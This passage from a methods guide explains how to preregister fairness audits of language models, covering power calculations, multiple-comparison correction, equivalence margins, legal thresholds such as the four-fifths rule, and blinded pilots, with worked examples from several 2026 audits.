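| Direction | "Gender affects the score" | Whether a result in women's favor confirms a suspicion of bias against them |
| Threshold and its source | "No meaningful gap" | Any tolerance that gives the desired verdict |
| Null hypothesis | "Worse than chance" | What chance means when a question has three possible answers |
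| Sample size and power | "Enough prompts for a reliable result" | When to stop, and whether finding nothing means anything |
| Exclusions | "We will remove invalid responses" | Whether a refusal is invalid |
| Correction for several tests | "We will correct for multiple comparisons" | Which tests count together |
| Verdict for every outcome | "We will assess whether the model is fair" | What to call a mixed or inconclusive result |

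The auditor needs some facts about the data before writing such a plan. Hofman and colleagues allow researchers to look at the data set before registering, including missing values and the range of each variable, but not at how the variables relate to the outcome. By the same rule, an auditor could count the applicants in each group but not look up how many the system selected.

### A registered protocol from Iraq

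*Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) describes a protocol for testing how language models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities. The researchers registered it on OSF on October 29, 2026, before running any model. They plan to test ten to twelve systems separately and will make no claim about models in general. They will name the systems and freeze the prompts in a dated addendum before the first run, so the October registration does not yet settle the first item in the table.

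Some of the prompts are pairs of ordinary requests that differ only in the group they mention. Others are questions that can't be answered from the information given. In one example, a student from Karbala and a student from Dhi Qar apply for a scholarship, one file arrives late, and the model has to say whose it was. The right answer is "cannot be determined". Many prompts are written in both Modern Standard Arabic and Iraqi Arabic, because the same team had found in an earlier benchmark that a family of models refused harmless questions about dialect as policy violations.

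The registration contains four hypotheses, which the team will test on each system:

- **H1:** The model refuses a request more often in Iraqi Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic.
- **H2:** On at least one social dimension, the model refuses requests about one group more often than matched requests about another.
- **H3:** The difference in refusals between groups is larger in Iraqi Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic.
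- **H4:** When the model names a person in answer to an ambiguous question, it chooses the one who fits the stereotype more than half the time.

H2 allows a difference in either direction. The other three hypotheses predict a direction, which makes the predicted effect easier to detect, but an effect the other way, however large, cannot confirm them. For H4, someone must also decide beforehand which answer is the stereotyped one. Two of ten draft questions failed a check for this. One was about traffic violations by men and women. Women are stereotyped both as less skilled drivers and as less reckless ones, so either answer could have counted as biased.

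The group definitions also caused a problem, because some pairs compared a province in Arab Iraq with one in the Kurdish region, such as Maysan with Erbil. A difference between them might reflect ethnicity as much as region, so Alseelawi and Aljumaily now label such pairs "ethno-regional" and are writing separate pairs within Arab Iraq.

Exclusion rules can decide the result of a refusal test. If the company hosting a model automatically blocks a request, the protocol counts this as a refusal, because discarding it as a technical failure would remove the behavior being tested. Answers that are still empty or cut off after several attempts are excluded from the stereotype test. In the refusal test, a cut-off answer counts as an answer if it already contains substantive content, and is otherwise excluded.

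The team also reviewed an early set of 58 items, in 25 groups, before finalising the plan. The first reviewer found that 24 of the groups needed correction. Three prompts asked for the quality that the test would measure, for instance by requesting answers "with the same depth and style", and five supposed dialect versions were empty placeholders. Teams can safely repeat this kind of review as often as necessary before registration, because it reveals nothing about how any model will behave.

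### How many pairs the test needs

H1 and H2 use the exact McNemar test, a test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. It ignores pairs in which the model answers both requests or refuses both, because they don't show which group fares worse. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model refuses only the first request, and c the number in which it refuses only the second. If the group makes no difference, each of these b + c discordant pairs is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of a split at least this uneven in one direction:

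p = 2 × P(X ≥ max(b, c)), where X ~ Binomial(b + c, ½)

(If b and c are equal, p is 1.)

Qistas plans 50 refusal pairs. If 30 percent are discordant, only 15 pairs carry information about bias. At least 12 of the 15 must go the same way for the result to be significant at the 5 percent level, since a 12 to 3 split gives p = 0.035 and an 11 to 4 split gives p = 0.118. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With 15 discordant pairs, the test reaches that power only if the model's underlying tendency is at least about 84 to 16. If the tendency were 75 to 25, which most people would consider serious, the test would miss it more than half the time.

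To convert a split into a gap in refusal rates, multiply the difference between its two sides by the share of discordant pairs. For 84:16, the gap is 0.68 × 0.30, or about 20 percentage points. Alseelawi and Aljumaily calculated the splits in the table for 80 percent power.

| Discordant pairs out of 50 | Smallest detectable split | Same effect as a gap in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96:4 | 11 points |
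| 9 | 91:9 | 15 points |
| 15 | 84:16 | 20 points |
| 25 | 77:23 | 27 points |

With more discordant pairs, the test can detect a less lopsided split among them, but the smallest gap in refusal rates it can detect gets larger. The same gap is therefore harder to detect in an erratic model than in a steady one.

The team has already raised the planned number of refusal pairs from 30 to 50 because of this calculation. At the same rate of discordance, 30 pairs would have detected only a split of 91:9 or wider. The team had written 16 pairs by the time of this report.

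A larger sample requires new prompts, because repeating the same ones adds no evidence about how the model treats other requests. Under the protocol, the auditor sends each prompt three times and records a refusal if the model refuses at least twice, so the three answers count as one observation. If 10 of 15 discordant pairs go the same way, the p-value is 0.30. Counting every repetition separately might give 30 out of 45 and a p-value of about 0.04 from the same prompts.

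Pairs that share a template partly measure the same thing. If each template yields m pairs and the correlation between them is ρ, the effective number of pairs is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In another part of the protocol, with two pairs per template and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1.3, so 100 pairs provide about as much information as 77 independent pairs.

### Holm's correction and the second run

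Holm's procedure is a less strict alternative to the Bonferroni correction. With m tests, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. If four systems have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two results are significant and testing stops at the third. Bonferroni would apply 0.0125 to all four, and only the first would be significant. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm in the set to at most 5 percent.

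The auditor still has to say which tests belong to the set, or family. Qistas has a separate family for each hypothesis. The families for H1, H3 and H4 each contain one test per system, and the family for H2 contains one test for each combination of system and social dimension. Comparisons within a single subject area, such as religion, or between two named systems are not registered tests, and the team will only describe them. It will mark any subset with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample".

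The protocol also requires two complete runs of every system. A hypothesis counts as supported for a system only if the corrected test is significant in both. If only one run gives a significant result, the verdict is "not replicated". Requiring both runs to agree protects against a fluke in the model's random output, but not against badly chosen prompts, because both runs use the same ones.

These safeguards reduce power, and the 84:16 figure assumes a single test at the 5 percent level. Suppose the team tests twelve systems on one social dimension and only one system is biased. Holm's first limit is then 0.05/12, or 0.0042, which requires at least 14 of the 15 discordant pairs to go the same way. The probability of detecting an 84:16 tendency in one run drops from about 80 percent to 28 percent. Requiring the same result in two runs lowers it to between 8 and 28 percent, depending on how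 similar the runs are. If the 50 pairs cover several dimensions, each test has fewer pairs and less power. Auditors should therefore calculate power for the complete decision rule before collecting any data.

### Choosing the right null hypothesis

The ambiguous questions offer three answers: two people and "cannot be determined". A model that always chooses between the two people at random will pick the stereotyped answer half the time. With three answers, a natural null hypothesis is that a model without stereotypes picks the stereotyped one a third of the time. A test of that hypothesis with 60 questions would flag the random model with a probability of 82 percent, although its fault is guessing when it should abstain, not stereotyping.

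Alseelawi and Aljumaily therefore count only committed answers, in which the model names a person, and compare the stereotyped share with 0.5. This also detects bias that the other test would miss. If a model answers "cannot be determined" 40 times out of 60 and gives the stereotyped answer the other 20 times, its overall stereotyped rate is exactly one-third, but all 20 of its committed answers are stereotyped. If stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers were equally likely, that would happen about once in a million tries.

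Counting only the questions on which the model commits makes the sample smaller. If the model commits on all 60 questions, the test has 80 percent power to detect a stereotyped share of 0.66. For the same power, the share has to be 0.72 if the model commits on half of them and 0.80 if it commits on a third. A model that commits less often is harder to test, so the protocol includes the commitment rate with the result.

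A model may also choose the wrong person because it has not understood the text. To check this, every ambiguous question has a twin with one additional fact that determines the answer, such as a receipt log showing that the student from Dhi Qar submitted on time. A system must answer at least 80 percent of the twins correctly. If it doesn't, the team reports its stereotype result as uninterpretable and runs no test. The 80 percent threshold is a judgement, and 75 or 85 percent would also be defensible. An auditor who set it after seeing the results could therefore choose a figure that excluded a system whose result they disliked.

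### A hypothesis that had to wait

Alseelawi and Aljumaily also want to know whether models write about some groups with less care, for instance when describing a job applicant from Nineveh and one from Basra. Testing this requires a written scoring rubric and two trained raters who apply it consistently. They had neither in October, so they postponed the hypothesis, writing that "we will not register a hypothesis whose instrument is unwritten".

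Without a rubric, "The model gives better descriptions of applicants from Basra" has no fixed meaning. The better description might be the longer, the warmer or the more specific one, and someone writing a rubric after reading the answers could choose whichever quality separated the groups. The team will register the rubric, a calibration sample and the required level of agreement between raters as a dated amendment before any scoring begins. In the meantime, it will run these prompts and archive the answers unscored. Because the answers will exist before the rubric, the amendment will be convincing only if the people who write the rubric have not read the answers.

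### Thresholds from the law

The best-known legal threshold for selection is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that American federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) found many ambiguities in the rule's definition and use. An auditor who registers only "compliance with the four-fifths rule" has therefore not specified how to judge a ratio of 0.78 from a small sample, or a ratio of 0.85 with a significant gap.

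The small-sample exception matters because chance alone can push the ratio of selection rates below 0.8. Suppose a tool selects 30 percent of applicants regardless of group. With 50 applicants in each of two groups, the ratio will fall below 0.8 nearly half the time. With 1,000 in each group, this will happen in about one in a thousand audits.

The rule's official standing has also changed. In an opinion of June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has moved to rescind them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had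 gone to the White House for review, and according to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. According to the EEOC's summary, the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Auditors can still register 0.8 as a threshold, but they now need a stronger justification than federal endorsement.

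An earlier audit, described in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), examined pymetrics, a startup whose software recommends job candidates based on how they play a set of games. The company promised that every standard model would have a ratio of at least 0.8 between the lowest and highest pass rates of the groups it compared. But pass rates depend on the score an employer requires, so a claim to comply with this four-fifths rule is incomplete without a cut-off. Pymetrics specified two, the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores, though its clients could choose others.

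A March 2020 contract set the scope of the pymetrics audit before it began. The auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule, the ratio or the choice of groups, and not to test combinations such as Black men or Asian women. They tried to make pymetrics' code release a biased model by feeding it manipulated training data, and failed. They also recalculated the ratio for one model using different ways of filling in missing data, and it stayed above 0.8 up to the 80th percentile. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the stated limits.

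Wilson and colleagues argue that auditors must insist on clear criteria ahead of time, because otherwise nobody can say what the audit is supposed to establish. The contract for the pymetrics audit ruled out a late change of measure, but pymetrics had chosen the measure. The auditors kept their methods secret from the company so that it could not prepare for particular tests. An auditor can register a plan and still keep it secret during the audit by filing it privately and publishing it with the results.

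New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes which ratio to calculate and for which groups, but it sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has therefore complied with the audit requirement as fully as one that publishes 0.95. The auditor has no threshold to adjust, but each reader has to decide what counts as a bad ratio. An auditor who wants to add a verdict has to choose a threshold and should register it before calculating the ratios.

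Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's purpose, but it doesn't specify the threshold values, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. Providers may test at any time during development but must do so before putting the system on the market. The requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

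Article 9(8) comes close to legally requiring providers to fix criteria in advance, but the word "prior" leaves a loophole. A provider could test a system, dislike the result, define a new threshold and test again, and the new threshold would still predate the second test. Article 9(8) also doesn't require the provider to file the thresholds with anyone outside the company. Registering them before the first test would be stricter on both points.

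### Thresholds from noise, harm and convention

Where the law sets no numerical threshold, the auditor can start from measured noise, for example by setting the limit on the counterfactual flip rate above the rate at which repeated runs disagree. But noise only determines what an audit can detect, not how much unequal treatment is acceptable. Limits based on noise alone would be loosest for the models whose outputs vary most between repeated runs.

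Expected harm is a better basis for deciding what is acceptable. *HALF* (2025), a framework for evaluating language models, sorts nine areas of use into severe, moderate and mild tiers because a biased decision about surgery should weigh more than a stylistic bias in a summary. An auditor can extend this reasoning to thresholds by estimating how many people a gap would affect. If 100,000 people from the disadvantaged group apply for something each year, a gap of one percentage point means 1,000 fewer of them receive a favorable decision. How tolerable this is depends on whether they are denied a loan or a discount voucher. The estimate will be rough, but readers can dispute the steps behind it.

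Many thresholds are conventions, such as a 5 percent error rate, 80 percent power or a gap of 0.05. The advantage of a convention is that the auditor did not invent it to suit the system. It may still be wrong for the case, and auditors can choose the convention that gives the result they want as easily as they can choose such a measure. They should therefore record in the plan where each threshold came from and why it fits.

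### What it takes to show that a system is fair

A significant difference is evidence of unequal treatment, but a non-significant difference is not evidence of equal treatment. Suppose that among 50 pairs, a model refuses only the first group's request 10 times and only the second group's 5 times. The p-value is 0.30, and a vendor might announce that the audit found no significant bias. The observed gap is still 10 percentage points. For n pairs, an approximate 90 percent interval for the true gap is

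(b − c)/n ± 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here runs from −2.5 to 22.5 points. The data are compatible with no bias and with a great deal of it.

To support a claim of fairness, the auditor has to register an equivalence margin, the largest gap they would treat as negligible. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least this large in either direction. The auditor rejects it if the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for each direction, and rejecting only if both are significant.

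This takes far more data than 50 pairs. If the true gap is zero and a share d of the pairs is discordant, the number of pairs needed for 80 percent power with a margin of δ is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / δ²

With 30 percent discordance, a margin of 5 points requires about 1,030 pairs and a margin of 10 points requires about 260. Fifty pairs are enough only for a margin of about 23 points. The four-fifths rule can also serve as a margin if the auditor requires the whole confidence interval for the ratio of selection rates to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. For a tool that selects 30 percent of each group, this requires about 800 people per group.

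Using an equivalence margin also improves the vendor's incentives. If "no significant difference" counts as a pass, a vendor can pass most cheaply by commissioning a small audit. With an equivalence margin, the claim of fairness fails in a small audit because the interval is too wide.

Qistas has no equivalence margin, so it can find unequal treatment but cannot certify equal treatment. Alseelawi and Aljumaily don't intend it to, and they will never label a model "neutral" in absolute terms. They require any report of "no evidence of an effect" to state the smallest effect the design could have detected. That figure is helpful but easy to misread, because a test with 80 percent power to detect an effect of that size still misses it one time in five. The interval around the estimate shows more directly which gaps remain plausible. They will also publish response rates next to the symmetry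 measures, so that a model that refuses everybody equally doesn't look fair.

Once the margin is set, the auditor can write down the verdict for each possible outcome in advance. For a margin of 5 points, the plan might read as follows.

| 90% interval for the gap, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −2 to 3 | Equal within the margin |
| 1 to 4 | A detectable difference, but within the margin |
| 7 to 15 | Unequal beyond the margin |
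| 2 to 9 | A detectable difference, which may or may not exceed the margin |
| −2.5 to 22.5 | Inconclusive |

The plan should also specify what the auditor will do if the result is inconclusive. Adding pairs until the interval falls on the desired side would bring back the problem the margin was meant to solve.

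## Running a pilot without spoiling the main test

The sample sizes above depend on numbers that nobody knows before running the model, such as the share of discordant pairs. A pilot can supply them, but it also produces an early estimate of the group difference, which the auditor should not see before fixing the criterion.

### What a pilot can settle

A pilot can show whether the prompts produce usable answers, whether the software that reads the answers (the parser) records them correctly, and what each reply costs. None of this requires comparing groups. *Instability Floors*, for example, dropped one model because its replies were unusable.

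The same study shows how to measure run-to-run noise. The researchers ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients without changing any patient's demographic description, so the runs could not reveal a gap between groups. The agent's action differed between two runs of the same case 8.7 percent of the time. The rate was lowest for escalation to intensive care (2.2 percent) and highest for caution about controlled drugs (17.9 percent). An earlier pass by the *Instability Floors* team, with only four patients, was misleading. It put the noise at 13.6 percent and found no changes in two of the six actions. Turning off random sampling eliminated the noise in three of four locally run models, so a pilot should use the same settings as the main test.

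A pilot can also show whether a measure varies enough to reveal a difference between groups. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compared how older and newer language models treat founders who seek investment. The Google and Mistral models chose to invest every time, so the decision to invest could not differ between groups, although the amount could. Checking for this kind of saturation was one of the two purposes of the pilot in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026). Researchers can spot a rate stuck at 0 or 100 percent without group labels, whereas Young and Matthews needed those labels to find in their pilot that the gap between women and men was already within the acceptable range.

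### Hiding the group labels

If a colleague deletes the group labels from the pilot results before the auditor opens the file, the auditor can still calculate the overall selection rate, the share of unreadable replies and the total number of discordant pairs, b + c, but not b − c, which shows which group did worse.

These totals reveal very little about the gap. If a system selects 30 percent of applicants overall, the variance of its yes-or-no decisions is 0.21. With two groups of equal size, the gap contributes a quarter of its square to that variance, so a gap of 5 percentage points accounts for 0.0006. *Instability Floors* gives a similar result for discordant pairs. If the system selects a person with probability p₁ under one description and p₂ under the other, and repeated runs disagree at rates f₁ and f₂, then

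Expected flip rate = (f₁ + f₂)/2 + (p₁ − p₂)²

A shift of 10 percentage points therefore adds only one point to the flip rate. The auditor can use the total for planning if the main test concerns the direction of the gap. If the registered criterion is the flip rate, the total is the result, so the auditor should estimate noise by repeating one version of each prompt.

Shuffling the group labels lets researchers test their analysis code on real data without revealing any real group differences. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an unregistered audit, the researchers looked at interim output while testing their analysis script. If they had shuffled the labels first, they could have debugged the script without seeing the real group results.

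Blinding has to cover the text as well, since a reply containing "she" reveals the label. Anyone who scores the answers should be blind too. *AEGIX PULSE* (Zhao, Chen and Chen, 2026), a company's test of its own writing software, hid the experimental conditions from the language model that scored the texts. Pooling the groups can hide a problem that affects only one of them, such as more refusals of requests about women. To catch this, the colleague can check each group's refusals against a limit and report only whether either group exceeded it.

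### When the pilot suggests the hypothesis

Auditors often write go/no-go rules, which state what the pilot must show before the main test can begin. These rules should check whether the audit works, not whether the effect it tests for appears. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a study of how language models reason about uncertain problems, required at least one of eight items to show the predicted pattern, and three did. If each item had a 50 percent chance of showing the pattern, at least one would do so 99.6 percent of the time, so the rule made little difference. A stricter version would have stopped the study mainly when the evidence was going against the hypothesis.

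Some pilots are meant to generate hypotheses, which is fine if the main test uses different data. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, 2026) examined whether a Portuguese model recognizes the moral theme of authority for the reasons the theory gives. The registration named a pilot on 300 texts as the source of the hypotheses and reserved 448 other texts for testing them. The pilot had suggested that the model relies on superficial cues, that it cites poor evidence when it errs, and that it follows the theory better when instructed in Portuguese.

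| Finding | Pilot, 300 texts | New texts, 448 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives that readers traced to superficial cues | 88% | 78% |
| Errors with poor supporting evidence | 76% | 54% |
| Advantage of Portuguese instructions, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy | 0.17 | 0.08 |

All three effects were smaller on the new texts, as one would expect when a researcher selects the most striking results of a pilot. The advantage of Portuguese instructions was no longer statistically significant. Combining the two sets of texts would have raised the estimated advantage to 0.12.

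The safest rule is to leave the pilot data out of the main result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared language models with smaller, compressed versions of themselves. Before registering, the researchers tried two pairs of models on one task each. They disclosed both trials, and their headline figures exclude all 99 results for those pairs, including results on tasks they had not yet looked at.

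### New items, new models and new runs

Fresh data in a model audit can mean new items, new models or new runs. New items are prompts or cases the auditor has not used before. New models are ones that have not yet been tested on the old prompts. New runs send the old prompts to the same model again, as in Alseelawi and Aljumaily's protocol, where the second run is a registered replication of the first.

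They differ in how much of the pilot's chance variation they carry into the main test. Suppose models on average treat two groups alike, but the gap measured in any one test varies. The choice of items contributes 9 units of variance, the model's peculiarities 3 and randomness between runs 1, all independently. A pilot finds a gap of 6 points. On average, 9/13 of that gap comes from the items, 3/13 from the model and 1/13 from the run, so a second test should find the following:

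| Second test | Shared with the pilot | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| New run | Items and model | 5.5 points |
| New model, old items | Items | 4.2 points |
| New items, old model | Model | 1.4 points |
| New items and new model | Nothing | 0 |

A test of a new model on the pilot's items is only partly independent of the pilot. If the women's names in those items also happen to suggest a poorer background, models trained on similar text may all respond to that. Models from the same company may also share other tendencies.

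Whether the main test needs new models as well as new prompts depends on the claim. In an audit of one vendor's tool, the model's peculiarities are part of what the auditor wants to measure, and the main risk is an unrepresentative set of prompts, so new prompts matter most. A claim about language models in general needs new models too.

### Preregistering for the next LLM

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) proposed running the main test on a model that doesn't exist when the test is registered, so that researchers can't adjust their prompts to suit it. The researcher develops a procedure on current large language models (LLMs), registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the test on the first qualifying release.

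Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers, neither of which concerned fairness. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so they took the correct share to be zero. In the other, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories in each pair. The later day had fewer calories about half the time. They imagined a researcher who wanted to find an effect anyway, and counted a "hack" if the model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-generated or chose the later day in at least 53 percent of the pairs.

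The pilot covered 14 existing models from four companies. Its 11 configurations varied the wording, the examples, the number of items per prompt and the randomness of the output. On March 25, 2026, the team registered the data, configurations, parsing rules, thresholds and eligible types of model. Grok 4.20 came out six days later and served as the confirmatory test. Five later models provided exploratory follow-ups.

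GPT 5.4, the last model before registration, produced seven hacks, and six failed on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models, most of which were in the pilot, 17 of 23 hacks in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task failed on the next model that gave valid output.

These rates should be compared with a baseline, because most configurations produced no hack. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results, or 24 percent, reached the threshold. After a hack, the same configuration reached it again on the next model 27 percent of the time, so knowing what had worked on one model gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next, which is what the protocol needs. But about a quarter of results showed an effect that wasn't there, because the 53 percent threshold is lenient. A conventional one-sided test at the 5 percent level would require 59 percent.

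Without registration, waiting for a new model would not have helped, because a researcher could still have searched the results and reported any hack that turned up. On Grok 4.20, five of the 22 combinations of task and configuration produced a hack, and four of those five had not produced one on GPT 5.4.

Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower more often, and found that the protocol did not noticeably reduce the chance of detecting real effects. For someone registering on a random day during the study period, the median wait for the next model was about ten days. When they considered one company at a time, at least half the hacks still failed, but the protection was weaker. For example, sending reviews in batches of ten produced a hack on three successive Claude models.

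All 20 models answered the same 100 items per task, so the main test used new models but no new items. A fairness auditor could follow this protocol and also use new prompts. The protocol does not suit an audit of a particular hiring tool, because testing the next model on the market provides little evidence about the one the employer uses.

### A holdout, a late pilot and two smoke runs

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested whether writing style affects how AI systems resolve complaints about banks. Two language models rewrote real American complaints in 36 styles that combined age, education, social status and place of residence, with instructions to preserve every fact. Three systems then chose among no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

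Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then drew 1,000 others for the confirmatory test and recorded a digital fingerprint of the selection before generating any rewrites of them. Priest then ran the frozen analysis once, on 72,000 texts. The test confirmed nine of the 12 predicted differences between styles. Complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated or higher-status people received slightly more generous remedies, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Two versions of the same complaint got different monetary decisions 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time.

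The UTC commit times show that the pilot with go/no-go rules came after this test. The pilot was preparation for a follow-up on which features of the writing, such as grammar or politeness, were associated with the gaps.

| Time in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19th, 05:15 | Priest registers the main hypotheses |
| 19th, 13:19 | Main confirmatory run |
| 19th, 23:29 | Priest records the main results |
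| 20th, 01:26 | Priest registers the 200-complaint pilot and its go/no-go rules |
| 20th, 02:41 | The pilot passes |
| 20th, 03:13 | Priest registers five hypotheses about writing features |
| 20th, 04:51 | Results of the follow-up |

The follow-up was only partly fresh, because Priest had not yet seen the feature scores for the confirmatory test but already knew how the remedies differed between styles.

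Priest also used smoke runs, which check only that the software works from start to finish. Before rewriting 55,800 texts to test a remedy for the gaps, Priest tried the procedure on five complaints outside the analysis set, and did the same before later checking whether the rewrites had preserved the facts. Five complaints are enough to reveal a broken file path but far too few to estimate a gap. Keeping them out of the analysis set also avoids disputes about whether they influenced the result.

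To qualify as fact checkers, the two language models had to flag at least 80 percent of texts in which Priest had deliberately changed an important fact. They flagged 99 and 98 percent. Such positive controls also show whether a decision system uses the text at all. Changing important facts moved the three systems' decisions 49 to 387 times as much as changing the style did. Priest ran these controls after the main test, but they would be at least as useful in a pilot, because a system that doesn't use the application will appear to treat every group equally.

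A pilot on simulated data might also have shown that the registered method for calculating uncertainty in one disparity measure gave intervals that were too narrow. Priest corrected the method after the main results were in and published both versions, and no conclusion changed.

### One amendment, on condition of recoding

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) examines how well published AI evaluations disclose contamination, which occurs when a model gets a test's answers by some means other than the ability being tested. Two outside coders scored each of 41 documents on eight variables. Fairness auditors who use human raters also have to decide what to do when a pilot shows that the scoring rules are unclear.

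Under the registration, the coders would first score nine pilot documents and discuss their disagreements. The team could then amend the rules once, provided that it gave the manual a new version number, recorded the reasons and had the coders score the pilot documents again under the new rules. Without this rescoring, the results would mix scores from two versions of the manual.

The pilot exposed five faulty rules, and the team amended them before anyone opened a document from the main set. The coders lacked the time and funding to rescore the pilot documents, so eight of the 38 documents behind the published disclosure rates have scores from the old manual. Angulo and colleagues disclosed this and calculated every rate with and without the pilot documents. The only rate that changed was the share of evaluations that fully reported safeguards against a model finding the answers during the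 test. It was 5 percent with the pilot documents and zero without them, because the only positive case was a pilot document.

Rescoring the pilot documents would have put all the documents under one manual, but the coders had already discussed them, so the main figures on agreement between coders use only the other 29 documents. Excluding the pilot from the disclosure rates as well would have been simpler because it requires no more work after the pilot. A condition that does require more work is easy to break when money runs out.

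### A pilot for a small hiring audit

Suppose a warehouse company uses a language model to decide which applicants to invite for interview. An auditor wants to know whether the model treats women and men equally, within a margin of 5 percentage points. The main test will use pairs of applications that differ only in the name.

The auditor writes 45 applications for use only in the pilot and uses five of them for a smoke run. Of the other 40, half have a woman's name and half a man's, and none appears under both. The auditor sends each of the 40 to the model five times, unchanged. For 20 of the 40, the auditor also sends a version without the forklift licence that the job requires, again five times. The pilot produces 305 replies in total (5 + 200 + 100). A colleague removes names and pronouns from the replies before the auditor sees them.

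The auditor writes the go/no-go rules first. The results here are invented.

| Check | Rule for going ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readable replies | At least 98% | 188 of 200, or 94% |
| Overall invitation rate | Between 15% and 85% | 68 of 200, or 34% |
| Effect of removing the licence | Invitations fall by at least 20 points | From 35% to 6% |
| Disagreement between repeats | No more than 25% | 14% |
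| Cost of the main test | No more than $100 | 2 cents per reply |

The first check fails. The colleague finds that the 12 unreadable replies give a reason before the decision, an order the parser was not written to handle. The auditor corrects the parser and reruns it on the saved replies, and all 200 are now readable. The figures in the other rows use the corrected parser.

The disagreement rate determines the size of the main test. Of the 40 applications, 29 got the same decision all five times, five split 4 to 1 and six split 3 to 2. Five replies form ten pairs, of which four disagree in a 4 to 1 split and six in a 3 to 2 split. The rate is therefore (5 × 4 + 6 × 6)/400, or 14 percent. If the names make no difference, about the same share of the matched pairs should be discordant, and the equivalence formula gives

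n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.14 / 0.05² ≈ 480 pairs

But 40 applications give only a rough estimate of the noise, with a 95 percent interval from about 7 to 21 percent. At the upper end, the test would need about 730 pairs. The auditor chooses 750, which requires 1,500 replies and costs $30. If the true gap is zero, the test's power is about 96 percent at the estimated noise and about 81 percent at the upper end.

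The auditor also decides in advance which changes to allow after a failed check. If the parser can't read the replies, the auditor may change the parser or the answer format. If the invitation rate is near 0 percent, the auditor may write stronger applications, and if it is near 100 percent, weaker ones. After any change to the prompt, the auditor repeats the pilot, because the noise may have changed too. If removing the licence makes no difference, the auditor stops the audit until someone finds out why. Replacing the fairness measure is a more serious change and needs a separate decision.

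The auditor then registers the 5-point margin and 750 new pairs, written from new templates, with one reply to each version. The auditor includes the pilot results in the registration and states that none of the 305 pilot replies will count toward the verdict.

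## Deciding whether and how to revise a criterion after the pilot

In the warehouse example, the auditor decided before the pilot which repairs to allow, such as correcting the parser. Replacing the fairness measure or its threshold is more serious, because either change can reverse the verdict on the same data. Such a change can still be justified, since a criterion that doesn't work gives a worthless verdict however early the auditor registered it. The auditor has to judge whether the reason for the change is good enough, and make the change in a way that lets readers judge the reason too.

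### Reasons for a change

Auditors revise criteria for five main reasons: an error in the plan, a step they cannot carry out, a measure that cannot show a difference, a new legal requirement, and a result they do not like.

An error in a criterion may be just an ambiguous sentence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* examined published claims that a compressed model matches its original and counted how many relied on too small an evaluation. The registration set a margin of 2 percentage points and added "(and at the claim's own margin when it states one)". The author took this as permission to use a different margin for each claim, which raised the count from 1 of 12 to 5, and a further ruling reduced it to 4. But none of the claims stated a margin, so the added words never applied. A dated amendment withdrew this reading after the figure of 4 had been public for ten days, and the corrected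 count was 1 of 11.

Errors also occur in code. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* used one stream of random numbers for all comparisons, so adding a model changed the other models' p-values. One adjusted p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim runs, although the data behind it had not changed. The researchers then gave each comparison its own random seed and used 200,000 random patterns instead of 10,000. Few people would defend the old code, but the researchers repaired it after seeing the p-value fall on both sides of 0.05.

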